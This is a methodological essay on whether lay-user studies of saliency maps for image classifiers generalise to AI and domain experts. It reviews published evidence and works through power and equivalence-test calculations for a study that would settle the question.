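Experts often want a saliency map for a different job, such as finding out whether a classifier relies on backgrounds. Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, collected in February 2024, and divides the studies by whether the task directs people's attention to the model or to the image. Tasks about the model include predicting its answers and finding its biases, while tasks about the image include naming an object or diagnosing a disease. The model was the focus in 54.4% of the studies, the image in 39.7%, and both in the rest.

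Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the model than in tasks about the image. The most consistent benefits were in detecting bugs and biases, where the location of the highlighted area can reveal the problem. Maps also helped people learn which of two similar kinds of leaf a network would choose, but not why it kept confusing two species of fox. In tasks about the image, there was little convincing evidence that maps helped, whether the images were easy or hard to classify. One exception was that people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

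In tasks about the model, the maps helped mostly when the model was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image, they helped when it was right. A lay result from one kind of task could therefore be misleading about the other, even if lay users and experts were identical.

One reply is to apply lay results only to experts doing the same task. This makes the premise true but narrows the conclusion. Lay results on checking labels would then apply to an expert who goes through a dataset label by label, but not to one who is deciding whether to release the classifier.

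Experts and lay users may interpret the same task differently, even when their instructions are identical. Müller admits that the boundary between image classification and tasks about the model is thin, and gives the example of accepting or rejecting a model's prediction, which the review counts as a task about the model. Yet the review counts the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues as image classification, although their participants also accepted or rejected a model's label. The task could reasonably belong in either category. An expert may treat it as a question about the network ("is this the sort of picture it gets wrong?"), while a lay user treats it as a question about the bird in the picture.

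### Who was in the samples

The percentages in Müller's review correspond to these numbers of studies:

| Participants | Share | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 61.8% | 42 |
| Not stated, presumably lay | 16.2% | 11 |
| Domain experts | 8.8% | 6 |
| Technical background | 7.4% | 5 |
| AI experts | 5.9% | 4 |

The imbalance extends to other kinds of AI explanation. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies of all kinds of AI explanation and found that 152 were aimed only at lay users, 23 only at technical experts, and 19 at both. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports 110 quantitative studies of lay users, 6 of technology experts, and 7 of both, but these figures come from Peters and Carman's collection and so aren't additional evidence.

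Of the papers Peters and Carman reviewed, 68.2% drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Quantitative studies with broader conclusions did not clearly have larger samples. Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 abstract would count as drawing a broad conclusion by this standard, since it describes the effect of heatmaps on "humans".

A less obvious problem is that the lay groups may not be entirely lay. Of the 152 studies aimed only at lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background. Experts in a lay group would make the two groups look more alike than they are. If a share $c$ of the "lay" participants are really experts, and they benefit like other experts, the measured expertise effect is

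$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\Delta$$

If one in ten supposed lay participants were actually an expert who gained nothing from the explanations, a true effect of 4 points among lay users would appear as 3.6. A few misclassified experts therefore can't hide a large effect, which makes the objection less worrying.

Small and unusual expert samples are more worrying. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes that researchers can recruit many novices through crowdsourcing sites but have more trouble finding AI or domain experts. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), many evaluations used college students, and a number of them had only two or three domain experts. Doctoral students in computer vision count as machine-learning experts, but they may not be typical of engineers who have maintained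 classifiers for ten years. Students arguably know the methods just as well, and sometimes better, but this is less relevant if the benefit depends on practice at spotting errors rather than knowledge of the methods.

### Did AI experts gain no more than lay people?

Müller found only two studies that examined the role of AI expertise. In one, a bug-finding study by Balayn and colleagues, experienced people relied on saliency maps more. Müller concludes from the other, a 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, that AI experts "did not gain any more benefits from saliency maps than laypeople".

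The experiment can't show that heatmaps helped experts no more than they helped lay users, because it had no confidence-only group of experts. It does support the weaker claim that experts using Grad-CAM were not more accurate on average than lay users using it. Heatmaps hardly helped lay users on this mix of images, but concluding from this that experts got no more help assumes that, without a heatmap, experts would have done at least as well as lay users.

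Müller uses the result to illustrate the argument that expertise can't supply what a saliency map leaves out. The argument may well be right, but it doesn't rest on a measurement of experts' gains. Balayn and colleagues had no group without explanations either, so neither study measured an expertise effect. Müller is suitably cautious and calls the influence of human characteristics "poorly understood".

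A later study of Müller's doesn't assume that lay results carry over to experts either. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) lists its use of lay people as a limitation and predicts that AI experts and railway experts would have judged the systems very differently from lay people and from each other. AI experts might have been more sensitive to what the system could actually do, and railway experts more concerned about danger. But this prediction is about how people evaluate a system. Experts could disagree with lay people about which errors are serious and still get the same help from a heatmap in finding them.

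Studies published since the review's search have included experts but haven't compared how much experts and lay users benefit from explanations. The 2024 bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had 18 machine-learning experts, all of whom saw explanations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students, each with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They looked at gradient maps for small pictures of clothes and everyday objects, and rated whether each map gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Those ratings don't measure whether the maps improved decisions. Xu and colleagues tested both lay people and physicians, but on different tasks.

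### The missing study

To settle the question, a study would recruit both lay users and machine-learning experts and randomly assign half of each group to see Grad-CAM saliency maps. Everyone would see the label and the confidence score, and the pictures, instructions, payment and attention checks would be the same for all.

In a study comparing experts with lay users, photographs of birds or dogs would leave more room for explanations to help than photographs of ladles and spiders. Most labels should be right, as they are in practice, but enough should be wrong to report acceptance and rejection separately. Peters and Carman recommend asking everyone about their technical background. A short test on how Grad-CAM works would be better, and a few questions about birds would show whether the experts also knew more about them. Giving salient-object maps to another group of experts and another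 group of lay users would show whether any expert advantage comes from information about the classifier.

The number of people depends on how much individual scores vary. Among the 2021 lay users, the standard deviation on ImageNet was about 6 to 8 points. Nguyen and colleagues found 7 to 9 points among lay users judging birds in 2022. Take 8 points, written $\sigma$, and $n$ people in each group. The standard error of the expertise effect is then

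$$\text{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this (80% power), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. For an effect of 4 points, this gives

$$n=\frac{4\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{4\times 64\times 7.85}{16}\approx 126$$

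That makes 504 people in total, 252 of them experts. Testing only whether maps help experts would take 126 people, because two groups of 63 are enough to detect a benefit of 4 points. Comparing the benefit for experts with the benefit for lay users doubles the variance, which doubles the size of each group. It also doubles the number of groups, so the total is four times as large.

The requirement changes quickly with the assumptions:

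| Spread of individual scores | People per group for a 2-point effect | For a 4-point effect | For an 8-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 283 | 71 | 18 |
| 8 points | 503 | 126 | 32 |
| 11 points (as on Stanford Dogs) | 950 | 238 | 60 |

If the 2021 experiment had included six more experts who saw only the confidence score, alongside the five experts using Grad-CAM and about 32 lay users in each condition, it would have had roughly a 12% chance of detecting a 4-point expertise effect.

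Recruiting 252 experts would be hard. One way to need fewer is to include more lay users, who are cheap to recruit. With 250 lay users in each condition, 84 experts in each would give the same power as equal groups, for a total of 168 experts.

Asking more questions would help even more, because most of the 8-point spread in scores is due to chance. If everyone had exactly a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, scores on 30 questions would still have a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Doubling the test to 60 questions would reduce the required size of each of the four equal groups to about 63 people if participants hardly differ in ability, or about 79 if their true abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points. However, a longer test would also tire participants more.

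Each person could also judge 30 labels with maps and 30 without, with the order of the two conditions randomized. Then 126 experts and 126 lay users would be enough, or fewer if people who do well without maps also tend to do well with them. But people who have just used maps may look at the next pictures differently. The 126 experts would be about twice the number of computer-vision students who rated maps in 2026 (65), so a few universities working together could probably recruit them.

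### No significant difference is not equality

Suppose someone runs the study with 32 people in each group and finds an expertise effect of exactly zero. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from −5.5 to 5.5. Although the result is as far from significant as possible, experts could still gain 5 points more than lay users, or 5 points less. For comparison, the largest benefit of any explanation for lay users on the 2021 ImageNet mix was 3.6 points. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no difference, and data from a small study usually won't, even if there is a difference.

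The same caution applies to the null effects in Müller's review. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Benefits appeared in 55.3% of these, null effects in 70.2% and harmful effects in 29.8%. These percentages total more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and Müller warns against reading much into them. Only 52.9% of all the studies reported statistical analyses of performance, so a "null effect" may be good evidence that a map made little difference, or may only reflect a small study with no obvious difference. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Pooling so many studies makes the average more precise, but an average near zero could still hide gains for some users and losses for others.

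An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups are similar. The researchers first choose a margin, $\delta$, which is the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and check whether the data contradict this assumption. This takes two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-\delta$ or lower and one against a difference of $+\delta$ or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

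With 126 people per group and a margin of 4 points, the possible results look like this:

| Estimated expertise effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.3 to 3.3 | −1.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent within 4 points |
| 2.5 | −0.3 to 5.3 | 0.2 to 4.8 | Undecided |
| 5.0 | 2.2 to 7.8 | 2.7 to 7.3 | Experts benefit more |

People tend to misreport the middle row. It isn't significant, so it could easily end up in an abstract as "experts and lay users benefited equally", although the study has not ruled out a difference of 5 points. In a very large study, a result could also be both significant and equivalent, meaning the difference is real but too small to matter.

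If the true effect is zero, 126 people per group give about a 75% chance of showing equivalence within 4 points, and 138 per group give an 80% chance. But a 4-point margin is wide here, because the two groups would still count as equivalent if lay users gained 3.6 points from an explanation and experts gained nothing. A 2-point margin would be more convincing, but it would require about 549 people per group, or nearly 1,100 experts.

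That is probably not achievable with 30 questions per person. Even a study with 40 experts, split evenly between maps and no maps and compared with 500 lay users, would estimate the expertise effect only to within about 5 points either way. This is a good reason to publish the confidence interval whatever the test result.
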